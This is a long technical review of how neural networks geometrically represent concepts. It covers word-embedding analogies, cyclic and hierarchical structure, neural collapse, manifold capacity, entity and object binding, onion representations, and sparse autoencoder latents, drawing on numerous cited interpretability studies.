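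Suppose sharing a value for royalty multiplies the chance of two words occurring together by 1.5 and differing multiplies it by 0.5. For sex, the factors are 1.2 and 0.8. "King" and "queen" then occur together 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 times as often as chance predicts, and "king" and "woman" 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 times as often. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so each attribute gets an axis of its own. Apart from a constant that is the same for all pairs, the vectors are

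king = (0.74, 0.45), queen = (0.74, −0.45), man = (−0.74, 0.45), woman = (−0.74, −0.45).

King − man + woman is then exactly (0.74, −0.45), the vector for "queen". Using the raw ratios instead of their logarithms adds an axis for the combination of royalty and sex, and the analogy fails once the embedding includes that axis.

Korchinski and colleagues found the same difference between logarithms and raw ratios when they used Wikipedia text. They tested a vocabulary of 10,000 words on a standard set of 19,544 analogies in 13 families, such as countries and nationalities. Embeddings based on logarithms were more accurate, and their accuracy levelled off as the number of dimensions grew.

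The model initially assumes that a word exists for every combination of attributes, which is false. But in a simulation with 12 attributes, analogies still worked very well after Korchinski and colleagues added noise and removed 85% of the words. Accuracy on Wikipedia also hardly fell when they set the co-occurrence of pairs such as "king" and "queen" to zero. This makes sense because these pairs are a tiny part of the table. With eight attributes there are 256 words, and the pairs that differ only in sex fill 256 of the 65,536 entries. The other entries still contain the distinction, since all the remaining words occur at different rates near male and female words.

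If both attributes were equally strong, the four words would form a square. The four seasons also look like a square when we plot them on their circle, so we cannot tell from the shape of four points whether a concept is a cycle or a combination of two yes-or-no attributes.

### Months, years and circles

Karkada and colleagues apply the same method to words that differ along a continuum. They assume translation symmetry, meaning that the co-occurrence of two words depends only on how far apart they are on that continuum. For example, January and March should occur together about as often, relative to chance, as June and August. In Wikipedia text, this holds well for months and years, and similarity falls roughly exponentially with the distance between them.

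For a repeating cycle, every row of the table is then a shifted copy of the row above. Such a table always has waves as its eigenvectors. The first pair, a sine and a cosine with one period per year, places the months around a circle. Later pairs have two periods per year, three, and so on. If we scale the year to length 2 and similarity decays as exp(−distance/σ), the amplitude of the nth wave approaches a value proportional to

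√(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²))

as the number of words grows. For σ = 1, which is half a year, the second wave is about half as strong as the first and the third about a third as strong. The circle therefore dominates, with smaller ripples in further dimensions. This could explain why the weekdays in Mistral 7B weave up and down through a third dimension. Years do not repeat, so their waves do not have to fit a whole number of periods, and they form an open curve.

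Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of large language models. The derivation uses only the similarities between the words in the set, so the twelve months can form a circle even if nothing in the model corresponds to a point between March and April.

After all co-occurrences between months were removed from a table of 25,000 words, an embedding with 1,000 dimensions still arranged the months in the correct order around a circle. Words such as "ski" and "beach" occur at different rates near different months, and a handful of strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order. The number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not enough to recover it.

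The geometry of a category's members depends on how they relate to the rest of the vocabulary, as well as on the similarities between them. Surnames may rarely occur together, but Italian surnames would share contexts that Korean ones do not, and this could group them by country. We should expect a regular simplex only if neither the similarities between members nor the rest of the vocabulary distinguishes some pairs from others.

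### Branches of a tree

Nava and Wyart extend the approach to WordNet's hierarchy. They assume that the average co-occurrence of two words, relative to chance, depends only on their distance in the tree, and that the resulting similarity is positive and decreases with that distance. Both assumptions hold approximately for the averages they measured, but individual pairs deviate, and the theorem does not account for these deviations.

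The proof uses the same kind of symmetry as the four-word example. In a tree with two branches at every split, swapping the branches below any concept leaves the similarities unchanged. Each eigenvector can therefore be chosen so that it either depends only on a word's depth or contrasts the two branches below one concept. Contrasts higher in the tree involve more words, and Nava and Wyart prove that the leading contrast at a higher split has an eigenvalue at least as large as that of the leading contrast at a lower split.

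We can check this on a tree of seven words, where "organism" has the children "plant" and "animal", "plant" has "flower" and "tree", and "animal" has "bird" and "fish". With the exponential similarity that Nava and Wyart fitted, the largest eigenvalue is 3.47, for an axis on which all seven words have the same sign. The next is 2.71, for the contrast between plants and animals. The contrasts between flowers and trees and between birds and fish follow, both at 1.80. Because these two eigenvalues are equal, the two axes are not uniquely determined, and axes found in real data may mix the two contrasts. Nava and Wyart therefore compare whole sets of axes, using a score that is 1 for a perfect match. For the first k axes of a tree of 15 words, the score expected by chance is k/15.

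Both the word2vec vectors and Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors matched the prediction better than shuffled vectors did, for trees under "organism", "cognition" and many other concepts. The test used only nouns with a single meaning in the chosen vocabulary and trees with exactly two branches at each split, so it favoured cases where the theory was likely to work. Nava and Wyart's proof covers only embeddings based on co-occurrence, so the match with Gemma is an empirical result that doesn't follow from the theorem.

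Word2vec shows the geometry without any special mechanism for hierarchies, so the geometry alone cannot confirm that a language model has such a mechanism. Interventions such as those of Sakata and colleagues are better evidence that a model uses its hierarchy.

Co-occurrence is unlikely to explain everything in a language model, because a word embedding gives each word one vector, whereas an activation also depends on the context. In an example from Karkada and colleagues, the circle of months becomes rounder from layer to layer when the prompt makes clear that "May" means the month. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* goes further, arguing that the geometry shared by different models "cannot be reduced to co-occurrence statistics". Across 23 models, it measures how a word's activation shifts when the prompt asks about, for example, its sensory properties.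 The main axis of these shifts explained only 7% to 15% of their variance, so context does not simply move all concepts in the same direction. These results limit what co-occurrence can explain about individual activations, but it could still determine much of their average layout.

### Neural collapse

Image classifiers can arrive at a regular simplex without any word counts. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three types of network on seven image datasets with equally many examples per class. They continued training long after the networks classified almost all training images correctly, and measured the activations in the last layer before the classifier. Four changes occurred together:

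- The activations of each class shrank towards a single point, the class average.
- After centring, the class averages approached equal lengths and equal angles, which makes them a regular simplex.
- The classifier's weight vectors lined up with the class averages.
- The classifier's decisions increasingly matched the rule of choosing the nearest class average.

The labels help explain the simplex. A label marks one class as correct and all others as equally wrong, so for a picture of a car, "truck" is as wrong as "dog". If the classes also have the same number of examples, the labels give no reason to place any two classes closer together than any other two. This resembles the surnames with equal similarities, except that here the equality comes from the training task rather than the text.

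*Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) connects the two explanations. When several words can follow the same context, the theory of neural collapse predicts a geometry based on the eigenvectors and related axes of a table of contexts and next words, with contexts that have similar continuations close together. If every context has exactly one continuation and all continuations are equally common, the link between continuations and distance disappears, and the theory predicts a regular simplex.

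*Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* argues that direct inspection of deep networks and of the inferior temporal cortex, a visual area of the brain, does not support the claim that collapse is general.

The average cosine between centred vectors, a common measurement, is also much weaker evidence of a regular simplex than it seems. In a regular simplex with K corners, the cosine between any two centred vectors is −1/(K − 1). But Abrahao (2026) points out in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* that the average cosine has this value for any K centred vectors of equal length. Centred vectors add up to zero, so the squared length of their sum is zero. Expanding that square shows that the dot products between different vectors must cancel the squared lengths.

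In the four-word example, the cosine after centring is 0.13 between "dog" and "cat" and −0.57 between "dog" and either tree. The average is still −1/3, the value for a regular tetrahedron, although the words form two branches. To detect a simplex, we need to know how much the cosines vary between pairs. Papyan and colleagues measured this variation and found that it decreased during training. Abrahao withdrew a claim from an earlier version of the same work because it had relied on the average.

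### How far language models collapse

Predicting the next token (a word or word piece) is also a classification task, with one class per token, but it violates the usual conditions for neural collapse. Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, list four problems, using a collection of simple children's stories with 29,233 different tokens:

- There are far more classes than dimensions. Their widest model had 1,024 dimensions, enough for a regular simplex with at most 1,025 corners.
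- The classes are very unequal. A token occurred about 16,000 times on average, with a standard deviation of more than 32,000.
- The same context can have different continuations. Over half of the sequences begin with "Once upon a time", and only three-quarters of those continue with a comma.
- Training usually ends long before the model predicts every training token correctly.

Wu and Papyan trained small models with 3.4 to 205 million parameters and grouped the final activations by the token that came next. In the larger models, the class averages were spread more evenly over a sphere, but they did not form a simplex or line up with the classifier's weight vectors. Overlap between classes was also more uneven in the larger models, which suggests that it concentrated in particular pairs. Part of the increase in unevenness may be an artifact of the measure, which divides the standard deviation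 of the overlap by its average, because that average shrank towards zero.

Wu and Papyan also report that larger models had much less variation within each class, but their measure depends on the overall size of the activations because it divides the variance within classes by the fourth power of the distance between class averages. Doubling every activation leaves the relative spread unchanged but cuts the measure to a quarter. They found that the class averages got longer with width and training, so we cannot tell how much of the trend is real collapse. In Abrahao's earlier version, the same measure had produced a false trend of two orders of magnitude.

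To avoid this problem, Abrahao splits the variance of the activations into three parts. In 13 of the 14 pretrained models tested, 79% to 91% of the variance was between contexts with the same next token, 4% to 13% was between tokens in the same category, and only 4% to 12% was between categories. GPT-2 XL was the exception, with 28% between categories, but its category averages lay almost on one line. The shares did not change consistently with model size, although the largest model had about 100 times as many parameters as the smallest.

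The ten categories came from a clustering algorithm and partly matched parts of speech, so the figures don't measure how much variance separates mammals from birds. They do show that language models are far from collapse. Gupta and colleagues' weekday clouds are consistent with this, since most of their scatter came from the surrounding text.

Abrahao argues that the variance within categories is stored information, not unfinished collapse. Suppose the next word is an animal and the context determines whether it is "dog" or "cat". If the activations for all such contexts shrank to one point, the model would have to give the same odds of "dog" against "cat" every time. For categories with two members, Abrahao proves that the variance must be at least proportional to the information the context provides about the choice. For larger categories, this is a conjecture.

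Unequal classes distort the simplex further. Zhao and colleagues note that the predicted arrangement then depends on how common the labels are. In Abrahao's theory, it also depends on how many different tokens a category contains. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, applies to every token's vector, so it acts more strongly on a category with more tokens and should shorten its average vector. Some differences in distance between categories may therefore reflect their size or frequency rather than their similarity in meaning.

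The amount of training also matters. Long contexts rarely repeat, so almost every context in the training data has a single continuation, which should favour a simplex. Zhao and colleagues tested this with an artificial language of two colours and four shapes. A typical input was an arbitrary number, "dark red" and "small circle", for which the correct answer was the single label "red circle". The training task treated the eight labels as unrelated, so the wrong answer "red square" earned no more credit than "blue star".

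Zhao and colleagues found that inputs sharing a colour or shape had similar activations early in training. This structure later weakened and the eight labels moved towards equal distances from one another, especially in larger models. A regular simplex can therefore replace a meaningful arrangement that the network had learned, so finding a simplex at the end of training does not show that the categories were never related.

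Real language models follow a different course, at least over the length of their training. In the Pythia models, the share of variance between categories rose sharply between training steps 32 and 64 and peaked at 15–21% within the first thousand steps. It fell to 5–7% by the middle of training, then grew again by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 in four of the six sizes. The OLMo-2 models met three of the four criteria Abrahao had set in advance for a similar pattern. Abrahao attributes the decline to the growing amount of context the models have to store, but acknowledges that the pattern is consistent with this explanation and does not prove it.

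## How do models represent which object something is?

Identifying an object can mean identifying what kind of thing it is. To do this, a network has to recognise a mug from any angle and in any light. But if there are two identical mugs, recognising both as mugs isn't enough to determine which one has coffee in it. Keeping track of which property belongs to which object is a separate problem, called binding. Researchers have described recognition with manifolds, but most of their evidence on binding concerns labels that are meaningful only in relation to each other.

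### One object, many views

*Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* (Cohen, Chung and colleagues, 2020) defines an object manifold as the collection of a network's responses to one object as conditions such as position, lighting and background change. The manifold a response lies on then identifies the object.

Manifold capacity measures how well a layer keeps these manifolds apart. Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky developed the theory in *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (2017). Suppose a layer with N neurons responds to P objects, and we assign each object at random to one of two groups. A flat boundary separates the groups if it puts all the responses to each object on the correct side. In a large layer, such a boundary almost always exists when P/N is small and almost never exists when P/N is large. The capacity is the value of P/N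 at which this changes.

If the response to each object never varies, the capacity is 2. For example, the responses of two neurons to four objects are four points in a plane. There are 16 ways to divide these points into two labelled groups, and a line through the origin can produce 8 of them. P/N is 2 in this case, and half of the divisions are possible.

Variation lowers the capacity. Suppose the responses to each object vary without limit along D directions of their own. The boundary must run parallel to all these directions, because otherwise some responses would cross it. The P objects therefore use up PD of the N dimensions, and in the remaining N − PD dimensions each object is a single point. At capacity, P = 2(N − PD), which gives

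P/N = 1/(D + 1/2).

A layer with 4,096 neurons could separate 8,192 objects with fixed responses, but only about 200 objects that vary in 20 directions.

Real responses vary by limited amounts, and more in some directions than in others. The theory therefore uses only the points that determine the boundary's position. Each manifold contributes at most one such point, called its anchor point, which depends on where the other objects are and how they are grouped. For example, separating a vase from a cabbage may depend on a different view of the vase than separating it from a birdhouse. The manifold's radius measures how far its anchor points scatter around its centre, relative to the typical distance between centres. Its dimension measures how many directions they scatter in. When the dimension is large, the capacity is approximately that of balls with the same radius and dimension.

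An anchor point can be an actual response or a point between responses, because if two points are on one side of a flat boundary, everything between them is on that side too. A finite set of responses therefore gives the same capacity as the polytope they span, and a ring gives the same capacity as the filled disc.

Cohen and colleagues measured these quantities in AlexNet, an image classifier, using the images it classified most confidently in each of 50 categories. Between the early layers and the last layer before the classifier, the dimension fell from above 80 to about 20, and the radius fell from above 1.4 to 0.8. The theory gives a radius of about 1.46 for points assigned to categories at random, so the raw pixels had almost no useful structure. By the last layers, the capacity was about ten times that of randomly grouped images. The same network with random weights improved very little,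 so the change came from training, not the architecture.

The lower dimension contributed more to capacity than the smaller radius did. When Cohen and colleagues kept the radius at its pixel-level value and let only the dimension change, they obtained 55% of the full capacity in the last layers. If training shrank every category to a point, as in neural collapse, the capacity would reach its maximum of 2.

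These experiments do not quite match the definition of an object manifold. A category such as "giant panda" contains many different pandas, so its manifold includes differences between individuals as well as between views. Cohen and colleagues also shifted or slanted single images, which gives smooth manifolds of one object. Capacity rose across the layers for these manifolds too, by a factor of almost 100 for the largest distortions. But shifting a photograph does not reveal the back of the object or change the light on it, so we know less about how these networks handle real changes of view.

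### Variation within a category and between values

"Manifold" has a different meaning here than in the work on weekdays, years and colours. The weekday circle connects different values of a concept, with one position for each day. An object manifold contains different responses to the same object, so the weekday equivalent would be the cloud of activations for Tuesday in all its contexts.

The same manifold of activations can be variation within a category for one task and a space of values for another. Suppose we turn a mug on a table and record a loop of activations. A network that only has to recognize the object as a mug should ideally shrink the loop, but that would remove the information about which way the handle points. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a network could keep both kinds of information by storing pose in directions perpendicular to those that identify the object, though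 they did not study how networks represent pose.

Object manifolds don't need an order among the categories, so this account applies to mugs and pandas as easily as to weekdays. But clustering similar categories lowers capacity overall. If the centres for dogs and cats are close together, a boundary that separates animals from furniture is easier to find, but one that puts dogs with chairs and cats with tables is harder to find, and random groupings include many divisions of the second kind. In AlexNet, the centres became less correlated across the layers, which raised capacity. High capacity is therefore evidence that categories are easy to separate, but not that a network has represented the relations between them, and representing a hierarchy well may even reduce capacity.

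### Labels that tie a person to a place

Object manifolds cannot distinguish two identical mugs, since both produce responses on the same manifold. Language models face this problem whenever a text mentions several people or things of one kind. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave models short texts, such as one saying that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and asked which city Bob lives in. The models could not have learned the answer during training, because only the text links Bob to Thailand.

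They propose that the model adds a matching label, which they call a binding ID, to each person and the corresponding country:

activation at person e in pair k = f(e) + b(k)

activation at country a in pair k = f′(a) + b′(k)

Here, f(e) represents Alice or Bob, f′(a) represents France or Thailand, and the binding vectors b(k) and b′(k) depend only on the pair. To answer a question about Bob, the model selects the country whose binding vector matches Bob's. The vectors b(k) and b′(k) can differ as long as later layers treat them as matching.

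Feng and Steinhardt tested this by changing activations in LLaMA-30B while it processed the text. They first replaced the activation at "France" with the one at the first country in another text. The model then gave the new country's capital for Alice and still gave Bangkok for Bob, as we would expect if the activation contained a country and a label for "first pair". They also changed the model's information about word positions so that the two names appeared to have swapped places. The answers hardly changed, so the model was not simply matching each person with the nearest country.

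A stronger test changes the labels but not the people or countries. Over many texts, we can average the activations at the first country and at the second, then subtract the first average from the second. The countries themselves cancel, which leaves b′(1) − b′(0), counting the pairs from 0. Adding this difference to the activation at the first country and subtracting it from the activation at the second should swap their labels. The table shows how often the model still answered according to the original text.

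| Labels swapped | Question about first person | Question about second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries only | 0% | 3% |
| People only | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Because there were only two countries to choose from, random guessing would have scored about 50%. Scores near zero mean that the model consistently matched each person with the other country. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, with scores of at least 97% in every condition.

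The last row shows that it matters only which labels match, and that the individual labels have no meaning of their own. Swapping both sets left the answers almost unchanged, just as renaming the corners of a regular simplex changes none of its distances.

### Discrete labels in a continuous space

Feng and Steinhardt found that the model accepts many more binding vectors than a fixed list with one for each pair. In the smaller LLaMA-13B, they removed the difference between the binding vectors of two pairs, which reduced accuracy to chance. They then gave the pairs new vectors from the plane spanned by the differences between the first binding vector and two others. They had measured these differences in texts with three people.

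When the two new labels were far apart in this plane, the model again matched people with countries correctly. When they were close together, accuracy stayed near 50%. Many of the combinations that worked were ones the model would not have produced for these texts, including some with negative coefficients. Feng and Steinhardt conclude that binding vectors occupy a continuous subspace in which distance determines how well the model can tell two labels apart.

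This distance does not measure similarity between the people or countries. The discrete metric, which only records whether two labels are the same, would be enough for the task, but the network implements it in a space where different labels can be too close to distinguish. A continuous subspace is therefore weak evidence that the concept it represents is continuous.

Binding vectors also transfer between tasks, though incompletely. In texts with three people, vectors from the capitals task itself gave 88% accuracy, vectors from a task about coloured shapes gave 71%, and vectors from a task with short biographies gave 47%. Random vectors gave 31%, about the same as guessing. The effect was clearer in larger models, and Feng and Steinhardt found a question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism. Their texts were short and followed templates, and most contained only two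 or three pairs.

### Retrieval by position, by word or by pointer

Longer lists show what the labels may contain. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) distinguishes three ways a model could find the answer. It could look up the second pair in the list (the positional mechanism). It could look for whatever belongs with "Ann" (the lexical mechanism). Or it could already have a pointer to "pie" and follow it back to that word in the text (the reflexive mechanism).

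The pointer is useful because each position in a language model can receive information only from earlier positions. In "Tim loves tea", the activation at "tea" can contain information about Tim, but the activation at "Tim" cannot contain information about tea. So when asked "Who loves tea?", the model cannot find "Tim" by looking for a name whose activation contains information about tea. It first has to get a pointer to "Tim" from somewhere else.

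All three mechanisms normally give the same answer, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed pairs of prompts for which the mechanisms give different answers. In one prompt, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the other, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. They copied the activation at the last word of the second prompt into the first and recorded the new answer.

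| If the copied activation means | The answer in the first text is |
|---|---|
| "The second pair" | Jam |
| "What goes with Ann" | Ale |
| "The word pie" | Pie |
| Nothing relevant | Tea |

"Pie" is also the correct answer to the second prompt, so the model might have been about to produce it when the activation was copied. Gur-Arieh and colleagues recognise this problem and use a separate experiment to support the pointer explanation.

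In lists of 20 groups, Gemma 2 2B relied mainly on position for the groups at the beginning and end. For groups in the middle, position accounted for only about 20% of its answers, and the model relied more on words and pointers. Many of the remaining answers came from groups close to the one that position would have selected. The overall pattern held in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. A simple simulation that combined position, words and pointers agreed with the model's probabilities for the next word 95% of the time.

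This need not contradict Feng and Steinhardt's finding that moving the names hardly changed the answers, because the two studies changed different kinds of position. Feng and Steinhardt changed where the words were in the text, while Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed which pair in the list the model looked up. A label for "second pair" can stay attached to a name even when the name moves.

If the labels encode places in a list, that would also explain why nearby groups are easy to confuse. Labels for neighbouring places may then be close together in the binding subspace, and Feng and Steinhardt found that the model confuses labels that are close. No one has shown directly that these are the same vectors, but the errors suggest that objects with no natural order can take on the order in which the text mentions them.

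### Storing a place in a list as a magnitude

A network can also mark an item's place without a separate label. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks to read up to nine random symbols and repeat them in order. A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and has to store the whole sequence in a single list of numbers, the hidden state.

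The smallest networks gave each symbol the same direction wherever it occurred and used the size of the vector to encode its place. For example, suppose the symbol A has the direction (1, 0), B has the direction (0, 1), and the first three places have the scales 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence A, B, A is then stored as

1 × (1, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 1) + 0.01 × (1, 0) = (1.01, 0.1).

The largest part points towards A, so the network outputs A first and subtracts (1, 0). This leaves (0.01, 0.1), in which B is the largest part. The network then outputs B and subtracts (0, 0.1), which leaves only the final A. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next.

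The symbol still has a fixed direction here, but "A is in second place" does not. The first coordinate works like a decimal number whose digits show where A occurs. A is in second place when this coordinate is 0.11 or 1.11, but not when it is 0.01 or 1.01. The two groups alternate along the line, so no linear probe with a single threshold can separate them.

Csordás and colleagues tried to replace individual symbols in the hidden state in three ways. They first looked for a separate subspace for each place, then for a separate subspace for each pair of neighbouring symbols. Finally, they used scaling, which in our example means adding 0.1 × (A − B) to change the second symbol from B to A. The table shows how often the network then produced the intended sequence.

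| Size of hidden state | Subspace for each place | Subspace for each pair | Scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

Scaling also worked in the largest networks, which have a separate subspace for each place, so its success alone does not prove that a network uses an onion representation. The evidence for one in the small networks is that scaling worked and the linear methods failed. Csordás and colleagues checked that the linear methods could find subspaces in other small networks, which had learned the task without receiving their own previous outputs.

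Lack of space may explain the difference. A network that gives every combination of 30 symbols and nine places its own direction needs 270 directions, while an onion representation needs only 30. The onion representation suits a task in which the network outputs the items in order, since it must remove the first four items to get to the fifth. Csordás and colleagues did not test whether transformers, the networks behind current language models, use it.

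This is a problem for the metric-space account, which treats a feature's strength only as a measure of how much of the feature is present. In an onion representation, dividing out each symbol's strength would preserve the symbols but lose their order.

### "Same object" is a relation between two activations

A network that processes images also has to determine which parts belong to the same object. Vision transformers divide an image into a grid of small square patches and compute an activation for each one. If an image shows two red cars, we can ask whether the network represents that a wheel and a door belong to the same car.

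Whether two patches belong to the same object is a relation between them, so no property of a single patch can settle it. Suppose patches 1 and 2 belong to one car and patches 3 and 4 to another. A probe could score each patch separately, add the two scores and classify the pair as "same" if the total is above a threshold. But the totals for (1, 2) and (3, 4) add up to the same number as those for (1, 3) and (2, 4), since each patch appears once in each sum. The first two totals therefore can't both be above the threshold while the other two are both below it, so the probe must misclassify at least one of these pairs.

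Multiplying the two patches' scores solves the problem. If patches on one car score +1 and patches on the other score −1, the product is +1 for two patches on the same car and −1 for patches on different cars. With three cars, we could assign each car one of three unit vectors 120° apart. The dot product is then 1 for patches on the same car and −0.5 for patches on different cars.

Each patch carries a label in this scheme, but the label is arbitrary. We could exchange +1 and −1 without changing any of the products, and +1 in one image is unrelated to +1 in the next. Objects in photographs have no standard order that would fix the labels, so it is difficult to study them with the usual method of averaging the activations for each value. Feng and Steinhardt could use this method because "first pair" and "second pair" meant the same thing in every text.

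Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, compared several probes on pairs of patches from photographs:

- A linear probe adds a score for each patch, as in the argument above.
- A diagonal quadratic probe multiplies matching coordinates of the two activations and adds up the weighted products.
- A full quadratic probe computes xᵀWy + b for activations x and y, so it can combine any coordinate of one patch with any coordinate of the other.
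- A pointwise probe first assigns each patch to a class or an object and then compares the assignments.

In DINOv2-Large, a model trained without labels to represent different views of an image consistently, the full quadratic probe was the most accurate from the middle layers onwards. It reached 90.2% accuracy at classifying whether two patches belong to the same object. Always answering "different" would be correct 72.6% of the time, because most pairs of patches belong to different objects. A threshold on the distance between the two activations reached only 77.2%, so patches of the same object are not simply close together in activation space.

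The probe's score is not a distance either, because Li and colleagues allow W to give some directions a negative weight, so a patch can receive a low score when compared with itself. Attention, which passes information between positions in a transformer, also computes a quadratic score for each pair, so the network could use this information. However, the correlation between attention and the probe's scores was low, at 0.16 and 0.20 in the two reported examples.

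The result depends on how the model was trained:

| Model | Training task | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | Match different views of an image | 90.2% |
| Supervised transformer | Predict the image's label | 84.2% |
| CLIP | Match images with captions | 82.9% |
| MAE | Fill in missing patches | 76.3% |

Li and colleagues also tested DINOv2 on an image with two identical red cars, another red car and a red boat. The early layers grouped patches by appearance, and the middle layers grouped them by object. The later layers increasingly grouped all the cars together. The middle layers can separate the identical cars only because the network receives each patch's position. Without positions, two identical patches in the same image would have identical activations in every layer.

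An object's identity is hard to distinguish from its location in a model's activations. Li and colleagues took four copies of the same car and subtracted the activations on one from those at matching places on the other three. The differences formed three separate clusters, which they interpret as object labels. But the cars were also in different places, and Li and colleagues count any effect of position as part of the label. The clusters may therefore reflect the cars' locations as much as their identities.

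Li and colleagues also took the part of each activation that the probe uses and shuffled it among the patches of an image. A standard score for separating individual objects fell from 35.1% to 28.2%, and the model did worse on its original training task. The shuffled part therefore contains useful information, though not necessarily only about objects. Li and colleagues say they have not established a causal link between binding and performance.

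### Objects that fade with distance

Average accuracy also doesn't show how the signal changes across an object. Two patches of the same object are usually close together, so a probe can score well by classifying nearby patches as the same object. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, measured how the probability a probe assigns to "same object" depends on the distance between the patches.

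For large objects in DINOv3, DINOv2's successor, the probability fell from 0.74 for patches less than three steps apart to 0.50 for those more than 22 steps apart. Objects of different sizes had similar curves, so the distance between the patches mattered more than the size of the object. Singal describes the decline with

P(same | distance d) = a × exp(−d/λ) + c,

where λ is the range over which the signal fades and c is the level that remains. The decline appeared with three types of probe and in CLIP as well, although its size depended on the probe.

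Some decline is unsurprising, since neighbouring patches tend to look alike. Singal therefore puts more weight on the score that remains after the decline and argues that it reflects the object's class. The probes correctly separated patches from different objects 12 to 13 percentage points less often when the objects belonged to the same class than when they belonged to different classes. With cosine similarity, the gap was only about 5 to 6 points. This fits the later layers of DINOv2, which grouped identical cars together. The remaining score is harder to interpret. In a second set of photographs it was about 0.43, low enough that the probe would classify the patches as coming from different objects. Its importance therefore depends on how much lower patches that do come from different objects score at the same distance.

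If patches 1 and 2 belong to the same object, and so do patches 2 and 3, then patches 1 and 3 must too. The probe's scores need not follow this rule, because the signal fades with distance. Along a train that crosses the whole image, the probe may classify every pair of neighbouring patches as belonging to the same object, but not the first and last carriages. The network could still recover the whole train by linking neighbouring patches step by step, but we could not see this by comparing the activations at its two ends.

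## Are the features called atomic indivisible, or fragments of something continuous?

Researchers often look for atomic features with sparse autoencoders. Each latent has a single direction, as an atomic feature does, so it seems natural to read it as one atomic concept. To label a latent, they collect the inputs that activate it most strongly and identify what those inputs have in common.

A latent's label describes a set of inputs, as Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, and very different concepts can produce similar sets. In a standard SAE, each latent is active on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose the seven weekdays are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, and a latent is active when the dot product with Monday's direction exceeds 0.8. The neighbouring days only reach 0.62, so the latent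 responds to Monday alone. Now suppose the circle represents hue instead, and every position on it can occur. The same latent is active on an arc extending 37° either side of its centre. If red is at the centre, we would call it "the red latent", and its top examples would not show that red continues into orange.

### Latents that come apart

The latents an SAE learns depend on the size of its dictionary. Where a smaller SAE has one general latent, a larger one often has several specific latents, which is called feature splitting. Suppose a poodle has the activation (4, 3) and a spaniel has (4, −3). With a single dog latent in the direction (1, 0), the best reconstruction of either breed is (4, 0), with a squared error of 9. With latents in the directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), the SAE reconstructs each breed exactly using one latent with a strength of 5. Keeping the dog latent and adding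 (0, 1) and (0, −1) would also be exact, but each breed would need two latents with a total strength of 7. The sparsity penalty therefore favours dropping the dog latent, even though both breeds have the same first coordinate.

The dogs in this example are just two points, so splitting doesn't show that a concept is continuous. But a continuous concept would keep splitting as latents are added. If every position on a circle can occur and only one latent may be active, the largest squared error is 50% of the activation's squared length with four evenly spaced latents, 15% with eight and 4% with sixteen. Seven weekdays, each a single point, need seven latents, and an eighth would not reduce the error. The difference is less clear in real activations, because each weekday is a cloud of points and an SAE can use spare latents to reconstruct the surrounding context.

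Splitting can make latents more specific, but it cannot isolate every concept. Zhang and colleagues prove that a group of standard latents that must all be active together can separate a concept from everything else only if no other activation lies inside the convex hull of the concept's activations. If the activations for some spaniels lie between those for poodles, no such group can pick out exactly the poodles.

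Latents may also have parts. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a proposal by Bussmann and colleagues that latents are combinations of more atomic ones. They looked for these parts with a meta-SAE, a second SAE trained on the first one's latent directions. For example, if the first SAE had latents for red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles, a meta-SAE could rewrite all four directions using just "red", "blue", "square" and "circle". This would show that the four directions share parts, but not that the parts are indivisible. We could train a third SAE on the new directions, and the method doesn't determine where to stop.

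A third doubt is that a list of latents leaves out how they are arranged. In 2024, Jake Mendel argued in Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* that we would not understand an activation space even if we had a perfect description of every latent. If we rebuilt the space from such a list and gave each latent a random, nearly perpendicular direction, the weekdays would still be there, but they would no longer form a circle in the right order. Mendel also cites feature splitting and the rich structure in two-dimensional maps of latents. His post reports no new experiments.

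Li and colleagues tested whether the positions of latents are related to when they are active. They used an SAE with about 16,000 latents for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and counted which latents were active in the same blocks of 256 tokens, across 50,000 documents. They grouped the latents by these counts, without using their directions. One group was active mainly on code and mathematics. The groups matched groups based on cosine similarity better than chance by 954 standard deviations. A classifier could also predict a latent's group from its direction, scoring 74 standard deviations higher than with random directions. These figures rule out chance, but they do not measure how strong the relationship is.

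Li and colleagues also looked for parallelograms such as man, woman, king and queen among the latents, but at first found mostly noise. After they removed irrelevant directions, such as one for word length, parallelograms in the model's own activations became clearer. They used known word relations to choose which directions to remove, so some of the improvement may come from the method itself.

Features can be atomic and still have meaningful positions. If "poodle" and "spaniel" are atomic but occur in similar texts, word statistics alone could place them close together. Li and colleagues' results therefore show that a list of atoms is incomplete, but they don't show that the atoms are fragments of something continuous.

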